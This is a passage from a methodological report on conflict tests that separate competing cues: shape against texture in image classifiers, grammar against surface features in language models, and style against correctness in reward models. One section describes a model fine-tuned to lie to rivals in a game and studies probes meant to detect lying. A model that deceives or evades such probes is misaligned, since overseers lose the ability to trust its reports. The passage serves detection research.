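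Kim and colleagues tried to measure how much shape and texture cues leak into each other. For each category, they compared networks' accuracy on the shape in stylised images with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer preserved shape as a whole, categories that were easy to recognise from silhouettes and edge drawings should also be easy to recognise by shape in the stylised images. Texture accuracy should be unrelated to accuracy on silhouettes or edge drawings.

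Accuracy on the stylised shapes correlated mainly with accuracy on the edge drawings, not the silhouettes. Style transfer therefore seems to preserve local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that shape information leaked into the textures. This evidence is indirect, since it rests on 16 categories, and networks may find some categories easier than others in any kind of image. But it agrees with the images, in which Kim and colleagues trace recognisable outlines inside several of the textures.

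So a texture answer on these images shows that the network classified the image by the material from the texture photograph, and that material includes colour and small contours. Based on tests that suppress one cue at a time, Burgert and colleagues think the original result may have reflected reliance on local shape.

### Can anyone recognise both cues?

Elephant texture made the keyboard unrecognisable, and Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues noted that many of the finished images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Style transfer has a setting that controls the balance between content and style, but the same setting can leave one object easy to recognise and another unrecognisable.

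Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. The researchers also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how often people give the same answer, corrected for chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of answers that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree if people answered at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people spread their answers evenly over 16 categories, chance agreement would be about 6%, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people named the same texture about a third of the time.

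The choice of categories explains part of this. According to Kim and colleagues, the 16 categories come from earlier work on how well networks cope with degraded images, which favoured large, rigid objects with clear outlines. Boats and cars, for example, have distinctive shapes but similar metal surfaces.

These figures also change how we should read the human score of 95.9%. Suppose people had no preference and picked at random whenever they recognised both cues. If they recognised shape 78% of the time and texture 42% of the time, independently of each other, about 71% of their answers that matched either cue would still follow the shape. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different people and procedures. It suggests that better recognition of shape accounts for a good part of the human score, but not all of it.

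The icons may account for some of the rest. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the 16 categories, and Burgert and colleagues argue that this could have nudged them towards shape, particularly when they were unsure what the task was. The experiment with different instructions doesn't settle this, because people told to click on the texture still had to find, say, an elephant-shaped icon to report elephant skin. In their own human experiment, Burgert and colleagues used buttons with the category names in alphabetical order and added a "not clear" button. But they didn't use those buttons with the conflict images, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the icons raised the 95.9%.

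Networks show the opposite imbalance. Kim and colleagues tested a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs on the stylised images, with all 1,000 labels available. On average, the networks gave the shape's label 4% of the time and the texture's label 21% of the time, so most answers matched neither cue. These figures suggest that style transfer causes a considerable distribution shift, although Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues chose it to avoid the shift that silhouettes and sketches cause. A low shape bias may therefore arise partly because the networks could not make out the shapes.

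### Keeping the texture inside the object

If background texture gives the texture cue an unfair advantage, one fix is to keep the texture inside the object's outline and leave the rest of the picture blank. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, did this with 40 silhouettes, half of them animals and half man-made objects. They filled each silhouette with part of a photograph of something else, for example a teapot with a golf ball, a camel with a zebra and an otter with a speedometer.

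They showed the images to VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. Its top prediction matched the shape's label for 5 of the 40 images, the texture's label for 4, and neither for the other 31. Pilot studies indicated that people readily named all the shapes.

To measure the network's preference, Baker and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the two labels, however small. Texture had the higher probability in 23 images and shape in 17, a weak overall preference for texture. The two kinds of object differed greatly, with shape getting the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The overall result therefore depended on the mix of images. More animals would have produced a strong preference for texture, and more tools and vehicles would have produced a preference for shape.

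Filling a silhouette with texture also removes everything inside the outline. A teapot filled with golf ball texture has no visible lid or rim, and a camel filled with zebra texture has no face. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues point out that internal contours, shading and shadows on the object also convey its shape, and that many tests of shape against texture leave them out. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used filled silhouettes as a control. People still went by shape, and the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. The team found these results much harder to interpret, because a filled silhouette does not separate shape from texture as clearly.

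In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) took the original style-transfer images and faded the background to white in six steps, from full texture to none. The stylised object kept its eyes, handles and other details inside the outline.

Tartaglini and colleagues also changed the task to resemble the "dax" experiments with children. A network was shown three images: an anchor, an image with the same shape but a different texture, and an image with the same texture but a different shape. They compared the network's internal representations of the images, taken from the layer just before its output, to see whether the shape match or the texture match was closer to the anchor. Every trial gives a result for either shape or texture, so none are dropped.

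With the full background, a standard ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 2% of trials. As the background faded, every network tested gave more answers that matched the shape. On a pure white background, ResNet-50's answers matched the shape slightly more often than the texture, and the vision transformers' answers matched the shape in 70 to 80% of trials. The team repeated the test with ordinary classification answers for the networks trained on labelled images and found a very similar pattern, so the new task does not explain the change.

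Fading the background takes away much of the texture, but it also gives the object a sharp edge against white, which makes the shape easier to see. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, so it does not show that ResNet-50's texture bias was mostly an effect of the background.

A follow-up with white backgrounds shows how much the results depend on such details. When the objects were a fifth of their original size and stayed in the centre of the picture, all the networks chose shape in 90 to 100% of trials, compared with 60 to 100% at full size. Neither size is neutral, because a larger object shows more of its texture. Even ResNets with random starting weights often favoured shape. They may have been responding to the overlap between two objects of the same shape in the same position. When Tartaglini and colleagues used simple new shapes and textures and put them in random places,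 the ResNets with random weights chose shape at about chance level, as untrained networks should.

Comparing a network's internal descriptions of images may not show how it classifies them. Two images can be close in the second-to-last layer and still get different labels, because the final step may weight some features much more than others. A tester who wants to know how the network classifies images should use its labels, as the team did when it repeated the test.

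A classifier may still rely on texture when the background is removed. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, trained small networks from scratch on images of 28 by 28 pixels. In the training images, squares were striped and circles were dotted, so either cue was enough to learn the task. The texture appeared only inside the object, on a neutral background, and the objects varied in size and position. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the objects by texture. Versions with textured digits and textured clothing gave similar results.

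Kayyam concludes that the preference for texture comes from the architecture of CNNs. The experiment shows that the networks can favor texture over shape without any influence from the background. But the networks were better at classifying images with only texture than images with only shape, and at that size a small square and a small circle differ by just a few pixels at the corners. The networks may therefore have favored texture because the shapes were hard to tell apart. To rule this out, one would have to train the same networks on untextured squares and circles and see how well they learn the difference.

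### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues built a set, REFINED-BIAS, that does not mix the two cues. It contains 6,000 images, 300 in each of 20 categories. People recognise ten of these categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, mainly by shape. The other ten, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral, have distinctive surfaces.

To make the shape images, a program separates the object from its background, blurs the inside to suppress the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. The amount of blur depends on the category. This keeps the outline and the larger details inside it, so an iPod does not turn into a plain rectangle. To make the texture images, the program cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, well away from its edge, and rearranges them so that they form neither the object nor a visible grid. The researchers then looked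 through the results and discarded the failures. Their main conclusions stayed the same when they skipped this step.

The REFINED-BIAS images are much easier to recognise. In a study with 66 people, accuracy was 99% for shape (kappa 0.98) and 87% for texture (kappa 0.80). CNNs choosing from all 1,000 labels averaged 46% on the shape images and 63% on the texture images. Part of the improvement comes from the easier task, because nothing in the image competes with the cue people have to name.

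For the same reason, no image in the set has two cues that point to different labels, so the images do not form a conflict test. In this report's terms, REFINED-BIAS is a large and careful collection of single-cue controls. Kim and colleagues maintain that it still measures preference, and does so more precisely, because it compares how well a network uses each cue in pure form. They argue that this avoids mistaking a failure to recognise one cue for a preference for the other.

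Comparing the two scores can miss a preference. The invented network from the first section could classify perfectly by colour alone or by size alone, so its scores would show no preference, yet it classified by colour whenever the two conflicted.

Real networks show a similar gap between the two kinds of test. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture on REFINED-BIAS, but strongly favoured texture on the stylised images. The gap is even larger after adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to its input. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% on the stylised images, but on REFINED-BIAS it scored only 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, both lower than the standard network's scores.

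Kim and colleagues treat the first result as evidence against the stylised images because adversarial training isn't meant to increase the use of shape, but training can have unintended effects. Both results could be correct if this network recognises shape and texture less well than the standard one but still classifies by shape when the two conflict. Kim and colleagues chose between the tests largely by which one matched their expectations about each training method, which can't show whether those expectations were right.

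REFINED-BIAS has further drawbacks. Its white contours on black resemble the line drawings that the earlier team gave up on, so distribution shift may again explain some of the networks' errors on shape. People classified 99% of these images correctly, while CNNs classified 46% correctly. The shape and texture images also come from different categories, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so a network may score higher on one half simply because the objects in it are easier. The choice of categories also affects the results. When the categories had less distinctive shapes and textures, training methods that should encourage the use of shape no longer produced a significant rise in the shape score.

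The most informative test set would include both clean single-cue images and conflict images made from them, for the same categories. The single-cue images would show whether a network can recognise each shape and each texture, and the conflict images would show which cue it follows when the two disagree.

### A checklist for conflict images

The following four checks apply to any pair of visual cues, although the examples come from shape and texture.

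- **Clean separation.** Write down what counts as each cue before making the images, and decide where awkward cases belong, such as the outlines of small bottles in a bottle texture. Then look for leaks. If the texture images should contain no shape, train a network on shapes alone and see whether it can classify them. Colour needs its own check, for example a greyscale version of the whole set. To confirm that a cue is gone from a set of images, train a model that can use only that cue, as Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues did with BagNets.

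- **Equal recognisability.** Test every network on each cue separately, in images as close as possible to the finished ones. The original screening covered only four networks and only the source photographs, so a newer network needs its own. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, show why this matters for models that receive conflicting text and images. They separate the strength of each piece of evidence from the weight a model gives to it, and this explains how a model can follow the text even while giving more weight to the image. For instance, text with a strength of 5 and a weight of 1 beats an image with a strength of 2 and a weight of 2. Where two cues cannot be made equally clear, the tester can weaken each one in steps and report where the answers switch from one cue to the other.

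- **Equal area.** Measure how much of the picture each cue covers, and keep texture out of the background unless the background is part of the question. A plain white background sharpens the object's outline, so it is worth adding a version in which the background has a texture that belongs to none of the categories. Vary the size and position of the objects as well. If the preferred cue changes with size, report the results for each size, because an average would depend on which sizes the tester happened to include.

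- **Human check.** Show the finished images to people who did not make them, and ask them to name both cues in each image. Ask a separate group which single category they see, with written category names instead of pictures and an option for "not clear". Remove images in which people can't find one of the cues, and do this before looking at the answers of the network under test, since a tester who knows those answers could, even unintentionally, remove the images that don't fit. Passing this check does not show that a network can read both cues, so it cannot replace the single-cue controls.

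## Building conflict texts for trained and prompted language models

Text is easier to edit cleanly than an image. Replacing "the" with "some" changes only one word, whereas giving a cat in a photo an elephant's texture also changes its colours and contours. But a sentence has many properties that could predict the label by accident, including its length, its first word and the position of its verbs, and the tester has to rule these out.

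*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, an early conflict set for text. HANS tests whether models that judge if one sentence follows from another merely look for shared words. A model that did this would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. Four models that had scored well on ordinary test data nearly always answered that the second sentence followed, and their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the pairs where it did not.

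A year later, Warstadt and colleagues controlled the training data as well as the test data. Their Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) pairs each of four linguistic cues, which take some knowledge of grammar to detect, with each of five surface cues, which anyone can see in the string of words. This gives 20 tasks, each with its own ambiguous training set.

### Eight sentences from one task

In one of these tasks, the linguistic cue is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface cue is whether the sentence contains "the". A program fills templates with words and produces the sentences in groups of eight:

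| Purpose | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | No | Yes |
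| Conflict test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Conflict test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |
| Template check | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | Yes | Yes |
| Template check | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | No | No |

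Every sentence contains a verb in the "-ing" form, but it is the main verb in only half of them. A classifier that searches for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence therefore could not tell the two halves apart.

The training sentences are ambiguous because a classifier can use either cue to put every "yes" sentence in class 1 and every "no" sentence in class 2. The conflict sentences show which cue it learned. They use a different template, with the main verb near the end instead of near the beginning, so a classifier can't succeed by remembering the form of the training sentences. For cues that depend on particular words, such as irregular past-tense verbs, the training and test sentences also use different words.

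The last two sentences in the table are a template check, which guards against a risk introduced by the new template. Suppose a classifier has learned to check whether the *first* verb is in the "-ing" form, a rule that fits the training sentences perfectly. In the new template, the first verb is "built" or "were building", which isn't the main verb. On the two conflict sentences, the first-verb rule gives the same answers as the rule about "the", so without this check the tester would wrongly conclude that the classifier was looking for "the". Both listed cues agree in the template check, so a classifier that uses either of them gets every sentence right, while one that uses the first-verb rule gets every sentence wrong.

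Nine further tasks, one for each cue, serve as single-cue controls, and their test sentences also come from new templates. Warstadt and colleagues scored models with the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and discarded a model's results for any cue on which it scored below 0.7 in the control.

The remaining two sentences are for *inoculation*, which means adding a few training examples on which the cues disagree, labeled according to the linguistic cue. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with such examples, or 10, 30 or 100 out of every 10,000. Inoculation can reveal a difference between two models that would otherwise both always follow the surface cue, since one may switch to the linguistic cue after ten counterexamples while the other still hasn't after a hundred. A model that ignores the counterexamples loses at most one percentage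 point of training accuracy, so the pressure to switch is fairly weak.

### Detecting grammar long before preferring it

The researchers tested 13 versions of RoBERTa. They pretrained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each version (trained it further on a specific task) 267 times, to cover all the tasks, all the amounts of inoculation and three learning rates.

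Most versions scored close to the maximum on most of the controls. Even those pretrained on 1 million words could learn to classify by the form of the main verb. Two linguistic cues were harder and took about 100 million words of pretraining: whether a sentence contains an adjective, and whether it has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" rather than "Sue is likely to sleep".

Preferring the linguistic cues took far more text. When the training data were fully ambiguous, all the versions with up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface cues. The public version often followed the linguistic cue, but it still followed the surface cue much of the time. Inoculation shows a steady change that this comparison misses:

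| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples needed for the linguistic cue to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often none |

For the easier linguistic cues, then, models needed at least a thousand times as much text to prefer a cue as to detect it. The top of the range is less certain because it rests on a single model, the public version, which also differed from the others in other ways. Its training data included news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books used to train the others.

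The preference also depended heavily on which surface cue was paired with the linguistic cue. Sentence length was a weak cue, and most models did not rely on it even without counterexamples. Title case (Capitalising Each Word Like This) was the strongest. The public version usually did not rely on the presence of "the", even though it predicted the label perfectly. An average over all 20 tasks therefore depends on the choice of surface cues, and more tasks about length would have made every model look better at grammar.

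### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

People now often give a language model a new task by describing it in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, instead of training the model. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so it has to work out the task from the prompt, and a handful of examples nearly always fits more than one rule.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built conflict tests from prompts whose examples fit more than one rule. One prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled "1" and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled "0", so the labels could depend on either sentiment or the subject of the review. They tested the model on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. Each test had 1,200 conflict items, half of each kind, and they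 averaged the results over three random choices of the 16 examples. They also shuffled the examples and corrected for any general tendency to answer "0" or "1", since models can favour the most recent label regardless of the text.

One study took its texts from existing datasets of reviews, online comments, sentence pairs and yes-or-no questions instead of generating sentences. In each dataset, it put the property that the labels normally describe in conflict with other cues, such as length, final punctuation and capital letters. It measured the *cue-choice rate*, the share of conflict items on which the model gives the label that a given cue points to. With two labels and two cues, the two rates always add up to 100%.

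The researchers compared two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which was trained only to continue text, and text-davinci-002, which had additional training in following instructions. On the reviews, both versions strongly favored sentiment over most rival cues. The two versions differed on the sentence pairs, where the normal task is the one in HANS. The table shows how often each version followed the rival cue. The last two columns show the results when the researchers tried to steer text-davinci-002 towards that cue, using either an instruction describing it or meaningful label words in place of "0" and "1".

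| Rival cue | Davinci | Text-davinci-002 | With instruction | With label words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 70.7% | 95.5% |
| Government text or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| Length of second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Negation in second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% | 63.4% | 33.8% |
| Words shared by both sentences | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

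Without steering, text-davinci-002 followed the normal task more often than any of the rivals, while davinci followed four of the five rivals more often than the normal task. Davinci's result may reflect poor performance on the normal task rather than a preference for superficial cues. In another experiment, Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. Averaged over the comments, sentence pairs and questions, davinci's cue-choice rate for the normal task rose from 39.5% to 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and text-davinci-002's rose from 59.1% to 68.5%.

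Steering worked well for the type of text but poorly for length and shared words. Labels such as "government" and "fiction" describe what the sentences are about, so the model can match a sentence to its label without using the examples. It can't do this with labels such as "short" and "long".

Instructions and explanations could change which cue a model used more than examples did. Averaged over all the rival cues, examples that showed which cue to use raised text-davinci-002's use of the rival cue from 30.5% to 51.6%. An instruction raised it to 54.7%, and a short explanation after each example raised it to 64.3%. Davinci hardly responded to instructions. Si and colleagues suggest that examples may work partly by helping a model recognise a task it already knows, rather than by teaching it a new rule.

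Both models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the design works with any model that accepts a prompt. A study of preferences should use labels that have no meaning of their own. An audit should use the exact prompt that people will use in practice, because a small change in wording can reverse the result.

A preference found in this way is also harder to explain than one found with MSGS, because the tester controls only the 16 examples, whereas Warstadt and colleagues could vary the pretraining. If a model relies on sentiment rather than punctuation, sentiment may be easier for it to extract, or its training data may have included thousands of reviews sorted by sentiment and none sorted by punctuation.

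### Moving a cue past a language-model judge

Developers often use one language model to assess the work of another. If an AI agent fails at a multi-step task, for example, a "judge" model can read the record and identify the step where the agent went wrong. To test such judges, researchers introduce an error at a known step in successful runs.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a shortcut in one of these benchmarks. It includes 311 runs, each 30 steps long, by an agent that plays a text-based game and writes down its reasoning. In 310 of them, the written reasoning stops right after the error because of how the error was introduced. A judge could therefore find nearly every error in these runs by picking the last step that contains any reasoning, without understanding the game.

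To see whether judges use this cue, Xu and Gao left the error where it was and had another model fill in the missing reasoning after it, through step 30. A judge should switch its answer to step 30 only if it looks for the last step with reasoning rather than for the error.

The first judges tested had no special training on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 had originally found 58.8% of the errors and Claude Sonnet 5 had found 57.2%. Their accuracy fell by 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points, respectively. In 361 of their original answers, the two had correctly picked the last step that contained reasoning, and none of these answers moved to step 30. This is good evidence that they weren't following the cue, though they had no particular reason to, since they had never seen the benchmark's answers.

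Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two smaller models on the benchmark, with two training runs each. All four judges scored at least 99.7% on the original records. On the changed records, the two judges with 1.5 billion parameters lost 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the two with 8 billion lost 35.7 and 30.9. The added text had lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so it was not confusing in itself. But at most 8.4% of any judge's answers moved to step 30, and most of the wrong answers named other steps after the error.

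A low rate of following a cue does not show that a model can do without it. Xu and Gao describe the fine-tuned judges as depending on the cue without following it. The design of the test may partly explain this. Step 30 is the last step, so filling in all the missing reasoning removes the point where reasoning stops instead of moving it. A judge that had learned to look for the first blank would find none, and might pick a late step more or less at random. Filling in the blanks only up to step 20, for example, would move the cue and keep it visible. In general, a conflict item should still contain both cues in the form used in training.

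Errors also tend to come with certain words, so in the same study Xu and Gao reworded the reasoning at the faulty step. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed. But a simple classifier trained on the original wording could still pick out the faulty step in 273 of 285 reworded runs, so most of the cue had survived and the test could not show whether the models relied on it. Checking an edit with a classifier that can use only the cue in question, as they did, is the text equivalent of testing images with a BagNet.

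### Style against correctness in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Testers can show a reward model two answers to the same question and see which scores higher, rather than having it sort single texts into classes. The pair is a conflict item if one answer is correct but plain and the other is wrong but longer or more elaborately formatted.

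*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer that mentions quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19.

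For the full benchmark, a language model wrote correct and wrong answers to 1,327 questions and then rewrote each answer in two plainer styles. Every answer therefore exists as a short summary, as a detailed plain text, and as a detailed text with headings and lists. Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine combinations. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the styles match in three, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in three. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, one of the leading reward models of the time chose the correct answer in only 46.6% of cases.

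All three groups are needed to interpret such a score. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and reported its accuracy for each group, averaged over five training runs:

| Which answer has the more elaborate style? | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% |
| The wrong one | 42.4% |

The middle row is a single-cue control for correctness. It shows that the model can often recognise correct answers when style gives no hint, so the 42.4% isn't just a failure to recognise them. If style made no difference, all three figures would be about the same.

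An average over different kinds of question can still mislead, because the style cue is stronger in some kinds than in others. The most elaborate correct answers are about ten times as long as the short ones for general chat questions, but only about a third longer for programming questions. Changing an answer's style can also change whether it is correct. A summary of a wrong answer may leave out the sentence with the mistake, so testers should check correctness again after rewriting.

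*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results by subject for five other reward models. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the models chose the correct answer for 26% of chat questions, 32% of programming questions and 85% of safety questions. The difference between the safety answers is obvious because one refuses a request and the other complies. Bugs in code are much harder to spot, which may be why even a modest difference in length often determined which answer the models chose in the programming pairs.

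A second test in the same study involves no rewriting. The researchers searched a large collection of real chatbot comparisons for cases in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the person preferred the shorter one. On 1,000 of these pairs, the five reward models agreed with the person 33% of the time on average (range 20% to 51%). The texts are more natural than those in RM-Bench, but this selection method makes the models look worse than they are. People sometimes choose carelessly, so in some of the selected pairs the longer answer really was better. A fair comparison would also include pairs selected in the same way in which the person preferred the longer answer, and pairs of equal length.

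### Text against image, with both cues in steps

If a model is given a photograph of a blue sky and a passage that describes the sky as grey, its answer to "What color is the sky?" shows which source it followed. Barua and colleagues collected 2,765 conflicts of this kind and varied the clarity of each source, using six levels of blur for the images and six levels of word replacement for the passages, for 36 combinations.

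They also measured the model's answer with only the passage, with only the image, and with neither. These are single-cue controls, but they produce a number rather than a pass or fail. Barua and colleagues then tried to predict the answer to the full item from these measurements:

s = π + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V

Here s is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If s is positive, the model gives the passage's answer the higher probability. The term π is the same log-odds when the model sees neither source. The evidence e_T is how far the passage alone shifts the log-odds from π, and e_V is how far the image alone shifts them, usually in the opposite direction. The researchers fitted only the weights β_T and β_V to the conflict items.

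They fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded and predicted the other 25. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the four models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that follows whichever source the model is more confident about did much worse, so these models seem to blend the two sources rather than choose between them.

This helps explain why the same model can appear to favour images in one test and text in another. In questions about scanned documents, the passages gave Qwen3.5-4B 1.44 times as much evidence as the images, but the model gave them 0.66 times the weight. The product is 0.95, a slight lean towards the image. In questions about photographs of everyday scenes, the evidence ratio was 2.88 and the weight ratio 0.68, which gives about 1.9, and the model leaned towards the text. The weight ratio hardly changed between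 the two tests, but the evidence ratio doubled. The passages stated their answers outright, while the model had to work out what the photographs showed.

The results for Wang and colleagues' reward model fit a similar pattern. When the styles matched, the log-odds of choosing the correct answer were about 0.9. A style advantage for the correct answer raised them by about 1.1, and a disadvantage lowered them by about 1.2. These figures are close to what we would expect if the effects of style and correctness simply added together, though averages over many different questions can't prove that they do.

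Position in the prompt is another cue that testers can overlook. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that if the passage always appears in the same place, apparent reliance on the text may partly reflect its position. Testers can separate the two explanations by showing every item twice, with the order of the two sources swapped.

### When the classifier is a probe

Probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity, also learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up the wrong cue. This matters because some researchers hope to use probes to detect when a language model is lying.

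*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) builds conflict items from a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite number to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true number and the number the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations has an ambiguous training set, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". The conversations with rivals, where the two numbers differ, are the conflict items. The model answers with letters whose meaning changes at random from trial to trial, so that the probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

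Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time, and scored the probes by how often they ranked a random trial with a secret 1 above a random trial with a secret 0, where guessing gives 0.5. At the network's last layer, probes trained only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. A score this close to zero means the probes were almost perfectly wrong, as we would expect if they tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same trials, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

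The second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples, so removing the ambiguity may not explain the whole difference. The secret number also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The result shows that information about the true number was still present, but not that the model used it.

Ambiguous data did not always produce the same kind of probe. Jayabahu tested 14 differently worded instructions on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a new probe for each wording on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, these probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while a probe trained with one reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 wordings. For the wording with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986, although both were right on every test conversation with an ally.

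Researchers can also use conflict texts to test probes proposed as lie detectors. *Position* (2026) describes honest texts, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, or an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, that have the surface features of deception. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive, which suggests that the probes respond partly to how a text sounds. Testing them on the opposite conflict, a deliberate lie in plain, neutral language, would show whether they also miss deception without those features.

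## Scoring the predictions

Suppose two networks classify the same 1,000 conflict images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Both networks choose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The tester counts how often each network's answer belongs to the shape's category, the texture's category or neither.

| | Shape | Texture | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 | 640 | 200 |
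| Model B | 16 | 64 | 920 |

The most direct score is the cue-choice rate, which the tester calculates separately for each cue:

cue-choice rate = answers that match the cue / all conflict items

Model A followed shape on 16% of the images and texture on 64%, while model B followed shape on 1.6% and texture on 6.4%. Model A therefore followed neither cue on 20% of the images, and model B on 92%. The rates don't explain those other answers. Model B may have recognised something else in the pictures, or nothing at all.

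### The same shape bias from two different models

The shape bias ignores the last column of the table:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

This gives 160/800 for model A and 16/80 for model B, so both score 0.20. Kim and colleagues object that a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The ratio shows which cue the model follows when it follows one of them, but model B does so on only 8% of the images. A model that guesses is equally likely to pick either label, so it scores about 0.50, the same as a model that recognises both cues and has no preference.

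Changes in the ratio are also easy to misread. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* compares a ResNet-50 with ordinary training to one whose main training task was to predict how far an image had been rotated. The rotation-trained network had the higher shape bias (32.3% against 21.9%), but it gave the shape label only slightly more often (14.2% of images against 13.5%). Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from giving the texture label less often (29.8% against 48.2%).

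Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, point out that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it now classifies by texture. If model A's 640 texture answers all became "other" answers, its shape bias would rise from 0.20 to 1.00 with no additional shape answers. They therefore also report the share of answers that match either cue. This share is 80% for model A and 8% for model B. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* also shows it, in small bars beside the main chart.

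Papers also differ in how they average the ratio. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* reports the median of the ratios for each category. Suppose model A's 800 usable answers fall evenly into 16 categories, and its shape bias is 0.05 in nine of them and 0.39 in the other seven. Pooling all the answers gives 0.20, while the median is 0.05. For model B, each category would have about five usable answers, too few for a meaningful ratio.

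### Accuracy under each rule

A tester can also treat each cue as a rule h and mark the model's answers f(x) against it. Si and colleagues do this for prompted language models:

accuracy under h = (1 / N) × Σ [f(x) = h(x)]

The bracket is 1 if the answer matches the rule and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all N test items. If every item is a conflict item, this accuracy equals the cue-choice rate. The two differ once the test set includes items on which the cues agree. Suppose the tester adds 1,000 matched images, and model A gets 900 of them right. Its accuracy rises from 16% to 53% under the shape rule and from 64% to 77% under the texture rule. The preference looks weaker, although the model has not changed. Accuracy under a rule therefore means little unless the tester reports the mix of items. Unbiased accuracy removes the effect of the mix by giving every combination of cue values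 the same weight.

With two labels and two cues, a model that scores 50% on conflict items may be switching between the cues, picking labels at random, or giving the same label every time.

### The Matthews correlation

Warstadt and colleagues score their sentence classifiers with the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no answers agree. Here the two sets are the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic cue points to:

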